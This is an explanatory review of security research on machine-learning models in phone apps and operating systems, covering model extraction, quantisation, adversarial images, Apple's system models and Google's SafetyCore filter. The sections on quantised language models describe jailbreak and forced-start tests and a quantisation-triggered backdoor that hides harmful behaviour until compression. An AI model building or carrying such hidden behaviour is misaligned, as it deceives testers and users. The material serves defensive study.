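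REOM works only on models it can translate to ONNX, so it would not work on models like the 16 that Deng and colleagues could not extract. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such models are safe from their method, but expect that someone could extend it with new conversion rules.

*NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool for recovering neural networks from compiled models. It uses a language model to interpret the decompiled code and identify each operator, runs the program to recover details such as the operators' settings, and then rebuilds the network in a standard framework. For compiled models without quantisation, the rebuilt network was nearly identical to the original. For quantised models, it worked similarly but was noticeably less accurate. The experiments used common published networks, so they don't show how well the tool would handle a commercial face-recognition model whose developer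 had also obfuscated the surrounding code.

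## Quantisation and pruning

Developers mainly compress trained networks by quantisation and by *pruning*, which sets the weights that matter least to zero. Both change the function the phone computes, so results from safety tests of the original network may not hold for the compressed copy. Researchers can measure the effect of compression more cleanly than the effect of a different task or architecture, because they can test the same network before and after compressing it.

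### The arithmetic of quantisation

As with the weights that REOM converted, the runtime turns each stored integer q into a real value r, using a scale s and a zero point z that apply to a whole group of numbers:

r = s × (q − z).

The scale is the gap between neighbouring values that the file can represent, and the zero point is the integer that represents zero. To store a number as an unsigned 8-bit integer, the converter reverses the formula, with rounding, and limits the result to the available range:

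q = min(255, max(0, round(r / s) + z)).

The most common parameters that Deng and colleagues found were 0.0078125 (which is 1/128) and 128. The paper labels the first as the zero point and the second as the scale, but this must be the wrong way round, because the zero point has to be an integer. With a scale of 1/128 and a zero point of 128, the formula gives these values:

| Stored integer | Calculation | Real value |
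|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 − 128) / 128 | −1 |
| 64 | (64 − 128) / 128 | −0.5 |
| 128 | (128 − 128) / 128 | 0 |
| 166 | (166 − 128) / 128 | 0.297 |
| 255 | (255 − 128) / 128 | 0.992 |

With a scale of 1/128, dividing a real value of 0.3 by the scale gives 38.4. The converter rounds this to 38, adds the zero point of 128 and stores 166, which the runtime converts back to 0.297. Within the range, the rounding error is never more than half the scale, about 0.004. Values outside the range can have much larger errors. The converter stores 1.5 as 255, which the runtime converts back to 0.992.

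In the paper's example, these parameters belong to a model's input, where they do the same job as normalisation. A pixel value from 0 to 255 is already a valid stored integer, and the formula maps it to a number between −1 and almost 1, so the app does not have to rescale the picture.

Precision falls quickly as the number of bits shrinks. Over the range from −1 to 1, 8-bit integers give steps of 2/255, or about 0.008. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so the steps grow to 2/15, or about 0.13, which is 17 times as coarse.

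### Weights, activations and training

*Weight-only quantisation* stores the weights as integers but converts them back to floating-point numbers for the calculation. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. *Full-integer quantisation* also covers the activations, here meaning the intermediate results that pass between layers. The phone can then do most of the work in integer arithmetic. When a layer multiplies weights w by inputs x and adds up the products, the two scales move outside the sum:

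Σ w·x = s_w · s_x · Σ (q_w − z_w)(q_x − z_x).

Every term in the sum on the right is an integer, and the phone rescales the total once at the end. Many phone chips compute this faster and with less energy than the same sum in floating point.

Activations are harder to quantise than weights because they depend on the input. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (Eslami Abyane and Hemmati, 2021) describes two ways to handle them after training. In *dynamic-range* quantisation, the converter quantises only the weights, and the runtime calculates a scale for the activations as the model runs. In *static* quantisation, the converter first runs sample inputs through the model and fixes a scale for each layer from the range of activations it records. This step, called calibration, depends on the samples. If they are all dim photographs, a bright one may produce activations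 outside the recorded range, which the model will clip.

*Quantisation-aware training* takes more computation because it requires further training. The training software imitates the rounding so that the weights can adjust to it. The graph of the rounding function is a staircase with a slope of zero on every step, so backpropagating through it would give gradients of zero and the model would learn nothing. Training software usually avoids this by rounding in the forward pass and treating the slope as 1 in the backward pass, a method that attackers can also use.

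### How common quantisation is

Three surveys of Android apps measured quantisation.

| Survey | Crawl | Models examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | September 2018 | At most 98 models in five formats | 8-bit quantisation | 6.3% |
| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | TensorFlow Lite models | 8-bit weights | 20.3% |
| | | | 8-bit activations | 10.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | May 2020 to October 2021 | 587 copies that loaded outside their apps | Any quantisation | 40.5% |

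These figures describe different groups of models, so they are not direct evidence of a steep rise. In 2018, quantisation depended heavily on the file format. Xu and colleagues found it in 66.7% of TensorFlow Lite models, 4.8% of TensorFlow models and none of those in Caffe, Caffe2 or ncnn format. They could analyse only 98 models, so the overall 6.3% represents about six. If those six include two thirds of the TensorFlow Lite models, the sample contained at most nine models in that format. The overall rate was low largely because TensorFlow Lite, the format in which models were most often quantised, was still rare.

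Among TensorFlow Lite models alone, the quantised share fell from 66.7% in 2018 to 20.3% in April 2021, reversing the apparent trend. This comparison is no better, because the 2018 figure rests on so few models. The 2021 figure seems to count copies, since the two percentages from Almeida and colleagues correspond to 291 and 148 of their 1,436 TensorFlow Lite copies. If the models with 8-bit activations also had 8-bit weights, about half of the quantised copies had only their weights quantised. This fits with the finding that 10.3% of the models contained a layer that converts stored integers back to floating-point numbers.

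The two later surveys cover overlapping periods, but their quantisation rates differ even for TensorFlow Lite models. Deng and colleagues found 238 quantised copies, 200 of them in TensorFlow Lite format. Their totals imply that between 271 and 306 TensorFlow Lite copies loaded successfully, so 65 to 74% of these were quantised, more than three times the rate on Google Play. Differences in precision explain only a little of the gap. Of the 238 quantised copies, 196 used 8-bit quantisation and 42 used 16-bit or other kinds. Even if all 42 were TensorFlow Lite models, at least half of the loadable copies in that format would still have used 8 bits.

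The gap in quantisation rates comes mostly from the number of unquantised models. The two collections have similar numbers of quantised TensorFlow Lite copies (about 291 and 200), but the Google Play survey has about 1,145 unquantised copies, compared with 71 to 106 in Deng and colleagues' collection. The survey also contains hundreds of repeated object detectors that Deng and colleagues did not find. If most of those repeats came from a software kit with unquantised models, one vendor's choice would have lowered the quantisation rate for the whole store.

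8-bit models were common in Android apps by 2021, but it is unclear whether they were the majority. The figures leave out commercial face-recognition models in private formats.

### Pruning

Pruning works because many weights in a trained network barely affect its output. In the simplest version, the developer sets the smallest weights to zero and retrains the rest to recover any lost accuracy. Other versions remove whole filters or channels, which leaves a smaller network with no unusual number of zeros, so surveys that look for zeros cannot detect this kind of pruning.

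Almeida and colleagues searched TensorFlow Lite models for layers whose names began with "prune_", a prefix that Google's pruning software adds during training. They found none, but note that developers often remove the prefix before release. A similar search found no *weight clustering*, in which many weights share a few values.

Deng and colleagues searched the weights of the 587 models and found that 23 (3.9%) were pruned. They counted a model as pruned if zeros made up more than a certain share of its weights and biases, giving 40% as an example. In 2018, Xu and colleagues found no models with this kind of optimisation, although TensorFlow was the only one of the five formats they studied that supported it.

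The two later surveys may be compatible. Almeida and colleagues also measured the weights and found that 3.15% were within a billionth of zero. If 3.9% of their models were pruned, all models were the same size and only the pruned ones contained zeros, about 80% of the weights in a typical pruned model would have to be zero to give that figure, which is a plausible level of pruning. The name search could therefore have missed about as many pruned models as the other team found.

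Almeida and colleagues took the 3.15% as a sign that pruning might be of limited use in these models. That doesn't follow, because pruning removes weights that are small compared with the others, and few of those would be within a billionth of zero before pruning. The figure is better evidence that developers had rarely pruned their models than that pruning would not work.

A more convincing reason for the low uptake is that pruning brought little benefit on the phone. In TensorFlow Lite at the time, a pruned model compressed better for download, but the runtime still stored the zeros and multiplied by them. Quantisation reduced the file size without compression and could also speed up the model.

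### Quantised image models under attack

Rounding inside a network can either remove a small disturbance or enlarge it. Suppose a layer rounds its results to the nearest 0.1. If an attacker's change to the image moves a result from 0.21 to 0.24, both round to 0.2 and the change disappears. If it moves the result from 0.24 to 0.26, the rounded value goes from 0.2 to 0.3, so a disturbance of 0.02 becomes 0.1. The rounding rule alone is therefore not enough to predict whether quantisation makes a model more robust.

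Deng and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen unquantised models from apps. They made a quantised version of each and ran six white-box attacks on both. They raised the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0 to 0.02 in increments of 0.001. A change of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture. At that budget, the share of altered pictures that fooled the models was 5 to 10% lower for the quantised versions than for the originals, apparently in percentage points. For the strongest attack, named C&W after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, it was only about 1 to 2% lower.

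Deng and colleagues cite two studies that found that quantisation hindered attacks, and a 2019 study by Lin and colleagues that reached a different conclusion. Deng and colleagues point out that the 2019 study relied mainly on two networks and quantised only the activations. That could explain the difference, since errors from rounded activations can grow from layer to layer.

Eslami Abyane and Hemmati ran a similar comparison on three benchmark models trained on ImageNet: MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They selected 3,000 images that every unquantised model classified correctly on a PC, and altered them with three attacks. Two were white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method and a version that repeats its step ten times. The third was the *boundary attack*, a black-box method that starts from an image the model misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original while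 the model still misclassifies it. They then ran the altered images through unquantised and quantised models on an HTC U11 phone, using both TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile.

Quantisation lowered the attack success rate in all 18 combinations of model, framework and attack.

| Attack | Median fall in the share of altered images that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 3.55 points |
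| Fast gradient sign, ten steps | 2.43 points |
| Boundary attack | 23.77 points |

The falls ranged from 0.47 to 37.5 points, and Eslami Abyane and Hemmati concluded that quantisation can be a simple defence that needs few resources. But they created every altered picture on a PC by attacking the unquantised model, so their experiment measures how well those pictures transfer to a slightly different model, not how well the quantised model would resist an attack designed for it.

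The boundary attack brings each picture as close as possible to the original, so the result lies only just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Almost any change to the weights will move the boundary a little and leave some of these pictures on the correct side. Even saving them as ordinary image files, which rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels, spoiled many of them. The large fall for this attack therefore mainly reflects how fragile its pictures are. An attacker who knew that the target was quantised could run the same attack on the quantised model or push the pictures a little further across the boundary.

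### Gradient masking

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower success rates in their own experiment to *gradient masking*. This happens when a model's gradients stop giving an attacker useful information even though small changes to the input can still fool the model.

A model with one input, x, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it outputs "melanoma" if its score is at least 0.25 and "harmless" otherwise. In the original model, the score is x. In the quantised version, the score is x rounded to the nearest 0.1.

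| | Original model | Quantised model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at x = 0.24 | 0.24, harmless | 0.2, harmless |
| Gradient at x = 0.24 | 1 | 0 |
| Input after a gradient-sign step of 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Answer after the attack | Melanoma | Harmless |
| Answer if the attacker tries x = 0.26 directly | Melanoma | Melanoma |

The gradient attack succeeds on the original model but fails on the quantised one, where the gradient is zero and so doesn't show which way to change the input. Yet both models change their answer at the same input. A tester who reported only the attack success rate would record a fall from 100% to 0%, even though the quantised model is no safer.

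An attacker can get around the problem in several ways. The simplest is to treat the slope of the rounding step as 1, which is also done in quantisation-aware training. In the example, this gives a usable gradient and the attack succeeds. The attacker can also compare the model's outputs at nearby inputs, or create the altered picture using an unquantised substitute model.

Quantisation reduced the success of the C&W attack on the app models by only 1 or 2%, which suggests that much of their weakness remained. Deng and colleagues explain the small reduction by saying that C&W depends little on gradients. This is doubtful because the standard version also follows gradients, over many steps and with a different objective. Whatever the reason, an attacker can choose the method, so a model's safety depends on the strongest attack available.

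The other result comes from black-box tests in which the team trained a substitute model on the target's answers. They needed about 2.4 times as many queries on quantised models (32,500) as on unquantised ones (13,333) to reach the same attack strength. With enough queries, success levelled off at a similar point on both, so quantisation slowed the attack but did not stop it. When the model is inside an app on the attacker's own phone, making the extra queries takes little more than time.

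Gradient masking is probably not the whole explanation. In the example, the gradient disappears because the model rounds a value that depends on the input. Rounded weights are constants, so they do not have this effect. If rounding changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.3, the gradient also changes from 0.32 to 0.3 and remains usable. Deng and colleagues describe most of the quantised models in apps as having quantised parameters. For models in which only the weights are quantised, the lower success rates would need another cause. The altered weights may have moved some decision boundaries away from the test pictures, in which case other pictures may now be closer to a boundary.

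To distinguish real robustness from masking, a tester has to attack the quantised model with a method designed for it and check that the attack's success rate approaches 100% as larger changes to the image are allowed. If the attack still fails when every pixel can be changed completely, the attack is faulty, because it could have replaced the picture with one of something else.

### Refusals in quantised language models

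With language models, the usual concern is whether a compressed copy still refuses harmful requests. Developers train the full-precision chat model to refuse them, but phones and laptops usually run a 4-bit copy, often made by someone else. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test public models that the researchers obtained or quantised themselves, so they provide evidence about the methods used for on-device models, but only indirect evidence about any particular app.

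Most of these copies use weight-only quantisation, and small groups of weights have their own scale. In one common format, each group of 64 weights has two additional 16-bit numbers, so the average cost per weight is

4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits.

Quantisation methods differ in how they choose the integers that represent the weights. Simple rounding takes the nearest value. AWQ rescales the weights so that those with the greatest effect on the activations lose less precision, while GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. GGUF, the file format of the llama.cpp runtime, supports variants from about 2 bits (Q2_K) to 8 bits (Q8_0).

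#### Good answers, fewer refusals

Developers often check a compressed model only for the quality of its answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether that is enough by comparing 45 quantised copies of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, with less compressed versions of the same models. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while answer quality fell by no more than 2. A tenth copy narrowly missed the quality limit.

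| Format | Copies tested | Copies with stable quality and far fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals, as labelled by the main AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

A Q3_K_S copy appears in the third column, although no copy in that format changed by 10 points on the judge's labels, because the study used more than one measure of refusal. On the measure used to select the copies, refusals fell by 68 points for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and by 62 points for the AWQ version. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they fell by 21 and 23 points respectively.

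Results differed strikingly between formats, even though AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M all use about 4 bits per weight. The two 1-billion-parameter Llama copies had some of the largest losses, yet scored more than 8 points higher on one measure of quality than the uncompressed model. Compression alone should not normally improve a model that much, so something else may also have changed, such as the software or the way it formatted the prompts. AI judges assigned the labels without human checks, although a second judge agreed with the first on about 90% of the 11,470 answers it reviewed.

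*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found smaller effects in the same direction when it tested five models at three levels of precision on harmful medical requests. At 16-bit precision, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%. Quantisation changed no model's rate by that much, so the choice of model affected refusals more than the choice of precision. The medical model Meditron-7B fell from 10.2% to 7.3% at 4 bits, a relative drop of 28% from an already low rate.

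#### Changes in both directions

Refusal rates can also rise after quantisation. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) registered a plan in advance and compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised copies. In the *forced-start* test, he gave each model 562 harmful requests, supplied the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant answer, and checked whether the model continued. In the *free-start* test, he gave each model 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get past the model's safety training, and let it begin its own answer.

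| Model | Change in compliance at 4 bits, forced start | Change in compliance at 4 bits, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only two changes, +6.2 and −10.3 points, were statistically significant in the main tests. The 6.2-point increase was for the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, which continued harmful answers in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The AI judge tended to miss harmful answers that the length limit had cut short. With Kaya's own labels for a sample of the answers, the increase was larger, at 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33).

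The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. This was not clearly an improvement, because the model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

Kaya also measured how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. An 8-bit copy is almost identical to the original, yet in the forced-start test its answers received a different label from the original's on 3 to 10% of prompts. About as many changed from refusal to compliance as the other way, so the overall rates hardly changed. One harmful answer from a quantised model is therefore weak evidence that quantisation caused it. In the Llama test, 67 of 400 prompts got a compliant answer from only one of the two models, 54 from the original and 13 from the 4-bit copy. The compliance rate was therefore 10.3 percentage points lower for the 4-bit copy.

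The next question was whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Let W be the original weights and E the errors that rounding adds to them. Kaya tested models with weights

W + αE,

where α = 1 gives the actual quantised model, α = 0 the original and α = −1 the mirror image of the errors. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to α, and reversing the errors reversed the direction of the change. At half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often. Shuffled errors and random noise of the same size pushed the models in either direction, with an average effect near zero.

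The effect therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed the same shift as the simply rounded copy, but the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B did not. Neither model changed significantly in the Q4_K_M format. This agrees with Kadadekar's results for Q4_K_M, though his AWQ copy of the same Llama model refused far fewer requests. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different AWQ files, which vary with the calibration data.

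Simpler measurements could not replace testing the refusals themselves. The format that most reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ability to predict ordinary text caused no significant shift in the forced-start test. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's activations, but Kadadekar found that this direction stayed almost the same in every quantised copy he examined, including those with large losses in refusal.

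#### When rounding restores unwanted behaviour

Some methods train the model during quantisation, which adds another possible source of harm. *Q-resafe* (2025) assesses quantised models with and without such fine-tuning. Its training sets include openly harmful answers, ten examples that encourage obedience without any toxic content, and ordinary task data. Testers who know only the number of bits would not know whether a model was fine-tuned, or on what data.

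Rounding can also undo safety training that made only small changes to the weights. In a 4-bit format with a scale of 0.1, for example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. If training a model to forget private information moves a weight from 0.27 to 0.33, that weight is 0.3 in the quantised copies of both the old and new models. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that the originals had been trained to forget.

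Two studies by Egashira and colleagues, cited by Kaya, show that an attacker can build a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves after quantisation. The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out the interval within which each weight rounds to the same value. He then retrains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its interval. Anyone who downloads and tests that model will find nothing wrong, but quantising it for a phone brings back the harmful weights.

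## Models that are not in the app package

An app can use a model without containing it. The phone may download the model after installation, the operating system may supply it, or the app may send data to a model on a server. The model's location determines what researchers find when they unpack the app and who can replace the model.

| Where the model is | Example | What the app package contains | Who can replace the model |
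|---|---|---|---|
| In the app package | A face detector in a camera app | The model file and usually a runtime | The app's developer, by updating the app |
| Downloaded after installation | A language model that a game fetches | Usually a runtime and the code that fetches the file | The developer or a software supplier, often without an app update |
| In the operating system | Google's Gemini Nano | Code that calls the system's interface | The company that maintains the system |
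| On a server | OpenAI's GPT models | Code that sends requests to the server | The company that runs the service |

Researchers who extract files from app packages obtain only the models in the first row. They can also search for runtimes to identify many apps that download models, but this doesn't give them the models. To find apps that use the operating system's models or a server, they have to look for the relevant calls in the app's code.

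File size is one reason to keep a model out of the package. Almeida and colleagues explain that in 2021 an Android package could be at most 100 MB, and that Google Play offered separate ways to deliver larger files. The image models in apps at the time were usually a few megabytes or less, so they fitted easily. Language models are too large to fit, and the smaller of the two in the game that *Less Is More* describes is a 614 MB file.

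### Models on servers

Almeida and colleagues also searched their April 2021 crawl of Google Play for apps that used cloud AI services. Their tool decompiled each app and searched its code for known calls to machine-learning services from Google and Amazon. It found such calls in 524 of the 16,653 apps (3.1%). Of these, 452 called Google's services and 72 called Amazon's, mostly to identify faces, read barcodes, analyse video and run chatbots. By comparison, 377 apps (2.3%) contained an on-device machine-learning library.

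In February 2020, 236 apps had an on-device library and about 225 called a cloud service. Over the next 14 months, the on-device group grew by 60% and the cloud group more than doubled. The paper does not give the number of apps in both groups in 2021, so the number in at least one group could be anywhere from 524, if every app with an on-device library also called a cloud service, to 901 (5.4%), if none did.

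The count of 524 could be too low because it leaves out services from other companies and apps that send data to their developer's own server. It could also be too high. Google's Firebase software included barcode reading and face detection that ran on the phone, and if the tool matched those functions, some of the 452 apps never sent a picture to Google. The figure is a useful historical baseline for how many popular apps contained code for these services, but it doesn't measure how many relied on a server.

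*LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of clues. Its tool collects the names of packages and functions in an app's code, the names of its asset files and the web addresses to which it sends requests, including the address of OpenAI's service. After discarding clearly irrelevant names, the tool uses the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to identify what each remaining name refers to and whether it involves AI. This can catch names that a fixed list of keywords could easily miss, such as "WordPieceModelPB", which GPT-3.5-turbo linked to a method of splitting text into pieces.

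The team applied the tool to 3,819 Google Play apps published between 2019 and 2023, and reported that it found 242% more AI apps than an earlier tool with fixed rules. Of 1,366 apps with AI, about 46% used computer vision and 47% used "data analysis". In the 2021 crawl, by contrast, vision made up 98% of the extracted models with a known task. AI that apps use without containing a model file may therefore be more varied, but "data analysis" is a loose category that could include ordinary software.

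Liu and colleagues checked their results by hand on 382 apps and found that precision and recall were both above 90%. The earlier tool had already identified all of these apps as using AI, so the check doesn't show how often their own tool flags an app that doesn't use AI. The team also chose apps for the main collection because their descriptions suggested AI features, so the results can't be used to estimate how common AI is in the store.

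### Apple's system models

Apple's devices come with models that no app package contains. Agyemang and colleagues looked for them in six system images (the files Apple's devices install their software from), on an iPhone X and on a virtual iPhone running on a computer. Their preprint reports 1,137 artifacts: 98 uncompiled model files, 909 compiled models and 130 loose blocks of weights.

| Source | Artifacts |
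|---|---|
| Virtual iPhone, iOS 26.1 | 463 |
| iPadOS 26.0.1 image | 253 |
| iOS 26.0 image | 248 |
| tvOS 26.6 image | 102 |
| iPhone X, iOS 16.7 | 30 |
| Additional files from an iOS 26.1 image | 19 |
| macOS 26.5 image | 17 |
| iOS 12.5.8 image | 5 |

Many of these are copies of the same model for different devices. All 22 uncompiled models for the iPad were identical to the iPhone versions. Of the 100 compiled models for Apple TV, 84 had the same bytes or metadata as a model elsewhere in the collection. But the macOS count is far too low because it covers only uncompiled files. The total leaves out 361 compiled models that a separate search found in a Mac's system folder.

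The team's inventory of the virtual iPhone lists 320 model files, including 32 for voice, 27 for ranking Spotlight search results, 22 for power management, 17 for sound analysis and 15 for text recognition. Among the iPhone apps with models that Hu and colleagues examined in 2022, the median app had two, so a phone would need about 160 such apps to match the number in its operating system.

Image networks are also less dominant than in the app surveys. Many of Apple's models are *tree ensembles*, which make predictions from a list of measurements. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements and ends at a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all n trees:

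F(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₙ(x).

Apple's models for predicting battery charging are made of decision trees. They have between 840 and 5,534 nodes (the questions and end points) and use up to 407 measurements. Suppose one tree adds seven hours to the prediction if the owner plugs in the phone after 10 p.m., and two hours otherwise. Moving the time from 10:10 to 10:20 does not change the prediction, but moving it from 9:59 to 10:01 adds five hours. The gradient is zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist, so it cannot guide gradient-based attacks like those that researchers run on ResNet-50.

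Some of the neural networks are much closer to benchmark models. The macOS image contains a 29.1 MiB VGG-16, about 6% of the size of the usual ImageNet version. It is probably the network without its large final layers, stored at 16-bit precision, which would take up about 28 MiB. The paper lists it among fine-tuned models.

#### File versions, precision and updates

Each Core ML model has a *specification version*, which identifies the generation of its file format. Among the 870 artifacts with a readable version, Agyemang and colleagues found every version from 1 to 9. Version 1 was the most common, with 351 artifacts (40%), while versions 6 to 9 together accounted for 202 (23%). A low number doesn't prove that a model is old, because Apple's tools can save a new model in an old version if it needs no newer features. But testing all of Apple's models requires software that can handle all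 nine versions.

The team counted 262 artifacts (23%) with declared reduced precision. Reduced precision here includes 8-bit integers, 16-bit floating-point numbers and weights restricted to a small table of values, so the figure is not comparable with the 20% of TensorFlow Lite models on Google Play that had 8-bit weights in 2021. The count omits 14 copies of a model that detects Siri's wake word, even though their metadata describes them as compressed to 8 bits. That model is a small five-layer transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

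Apple can change some of these models without updating the operating system. Some are part of the system, but others are downloaded separately, including variants that Apple compares in trials. On the virtual iPhone, a message filter for Brazilian Portuguese at first failed to load because the phone had not yet downloaded a file it needed. It worked in a later session.

Eleven artifacts, all copies of three models, can be retrained on the device, so they could differ even between two phones with the same software. The three models predict a person's interactions, the bandwidth available for streaming and whether the person will use a widget. The app surveys found no models in use that can be retrained on the device.

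### Message filters that differ by language

Apple's text message filter labels each message as promotional or transactional (for example, a delivery notice), and a second model sorts the transactional messages into orders, reminders, finance and others. The models vary with the phone's region and language. The Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese models take text as input and use a nine-layer network that slides filters along the sequence of words. The US English models have 21 layers and take a 512-by-256 array of numbers, which another part of the system must prepare from the text.

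To compare their accuracy, Agyemang and colleagues used 20 messages.

| Filter | Network | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Indian English | Nine layers | 20 of 20 |
| From the iPhone X | The same general type | 20 of 20 |
| Brazilian Portuguese, older model | Not reconstructed | 17 of 20 |
| Brazilian Portuguese, main model | Nine layers | 11 of 20 |
| US English | 21 layers | Not measured |

With only 20 messages, a model with a perfect score could have a true accuracy as low as 83%, and one that got 11 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 77% (95% intervals). The language of the messages is also a problem, because the team used the same 20 for every model. Unless the set mixed languages, at least one filter was tested in a language Apple had not designed it for.

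The main Brazilian filter labelled almost everything as transactional, including nine of the ten promotional messages. Agyemang and colleagues suspect a fault in the *embedding*, the step that turns words into numbers. Such a fault would make the 55% result a poor estimate of how well the filter works for people in Brazil. The researchers read the difference in network design directly from the files, so it is much better established. The results of a robustness test on the Indian filter wouldn't necessarily apply to the US one, even though both do the same job on the same kind of phone.

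### Altered inputs to Apple's models

Agyemang and colleagues also ran black-box tests to measure the models' *flip rate*, the share of inputs for which an alteration changed the model's answer. The tests covered 221 model copies, 155 of which the team had first converted from Apple's compiled format into one that runs on a desktop computer. The following table gives the highest flip rates for several models.

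| Model | Alteration | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Indian-English message filter | Invisible characters between letters | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Indian-English message categories | Latin letters replaced with similar Cyrillic ones | 50% |
| US-English message filter, with a substitute input stage | Invisible characters | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Income-category model | Half of the measurements removed | 67% |
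| Battery-charging model | Half of the measurements removed | 61% |
| Pitch-detection model | Extreme values | 100% |

The result for the Indian-English filter is the most relevant to everyday use, because anyone who sends a text message can insert invisible characters without the recipient seeing a difference. The filter labelled all 20 messages correctly before the change and 13 of them incorrectly after it. The sample is small, so the 65% error rate has a 95% interval of about 41 to 85%. The team got exactly the same results on copies from three sources, as expected, since the files are identical.

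The evidence for the US-English result is much weaker. Agyemang and colleagues couldn't find the part of Apple's software that turns text into the array of numbers the model expects, so they wrote a substitute that gave each character its own pseudo-random list of 256 numbers. The network hadn't been trained on those numbers, so its answers may have been close to arbitrary even before the researchers altered the messages. They describe the 70% as an approximate upper bound for the real system, but the real rate could be higher.

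Most of the alterations to tree ensembles were too crude to count as adversarial examples. Removing half of a battery model's measurements, or multiplying them all by ten, gives it a very different description of the phone, so a changed prediction may be reasonable. These tests can show what happens when another part of the system supplies faulty data, but they don't measure how well a model resists small, deliberate changes. The results varied widely. A model that estimates the light in a scene did not change its answer in any of 1,560 tests.

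The full results contain 82,092 records, which makes the study look larger than it is. For one copy of the Brazilian message filter, the 1,422 records appear to come from the same 20 messages, each altered in about 71 ways. More alterations help the team find a weakness, but they don't make up for the small number of messages.

In another test, which needed no alterations, the filters labelled eight or nine out of ten invented phishing messages as transactional. The filters have no label for phishing, so this is mainly a mismatch between what the models do and what someone might expect of a message filter. The team did not test whether an iPhone would have put the messages in the main inbox.

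Agyemang and colleagues reported three problems to Apple: a model that crashes the program loading it, and two cases of internal information left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but decided that none of the three crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agree. They didn't report the phishing results, and the three reports didn't cover the altered-message tests, so Apple's decision doesn't settle how serious those weaknesses are. The accuracy scores and the tests of converted models come from desktop software, which may not behave exactly like a phone.

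### SafetyCore on Android

In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service that detects nudity and other sensitive content in images without sending them to a server. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, of the French AI security company Skyld AI, examined it on a Pixel 6 with Android 15 in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025). At the time, only Google Messages used the service, to blur flagged images and display a warning.

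The researchers found the model among files that the service had downloaded, so unpacking Google Messages would not have revealed it. It is an image classifier in TensorFlow Lite format with 8-bit weights. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs four scores. It has the shortcut connections typical of ResNet, so it resembles benchmark models more than most app models do. The researchers had no documentation for the scores, but explicit images pushed at least one above 0.5 and harmless images did not.

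To attack the model, Guyomard and colleagues converted it to PyTorch with REOM, the tool by Zhou and colleagues. They noticed no significant difference between the original and the converted version. They then made small changes to three harmless pictures, and the original model classified all three altered pictures as explicit. When they sent the altered pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred them.

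The experiment shows that the attack can work in the finished product, but not how often, because the paper gives no success rate and doesn't say how many pictures the team tried. The paper says the same method can make explicit pictures pass as harmless, but doesn't illustrate this for ethical reasons. It also assumes that all Android devices share the same model, although it reports tests on one version of the service. If the assumption is correct, a single successful attack could affect a very large number of phones, and Google could stop it by replacing that model.

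### Language models in apps

Developers of language-model apps have mostly relied on servers. In *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025) examined the source code of 149 Android apps on GitHub and recorded how each app accessed its language model.

| How the app reaches the model | Apps |
|---|---|
| Through a vendor's programming interface | 132 |
| Through a vendor's website, displayed inside the app | 6 |
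| On a server that the developer or user runs | 5 |
| On the phone only | 2 |
| A combination | 4 |

Two of the four combined apps could also run a model locally, which brings the total to four of the 149 (3%). OpenAI's models appeared in 111 apps, Google's in 41, Mistral's in seven, Meta's in six and Anthropic's in five. Some apps supported several vendors.

These apps are not typical of what people have on their phones. At least half had only one contributor, and 84 were chatbots, many of which did little more than send questions to someone else's model. The results also change if the apps are weighted by popularity, because the three with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) could all run models locally and together had about 90% of the stars in the sample. Nearly all of those stars belonged to AppFlowy, a note-taking and productivity app.

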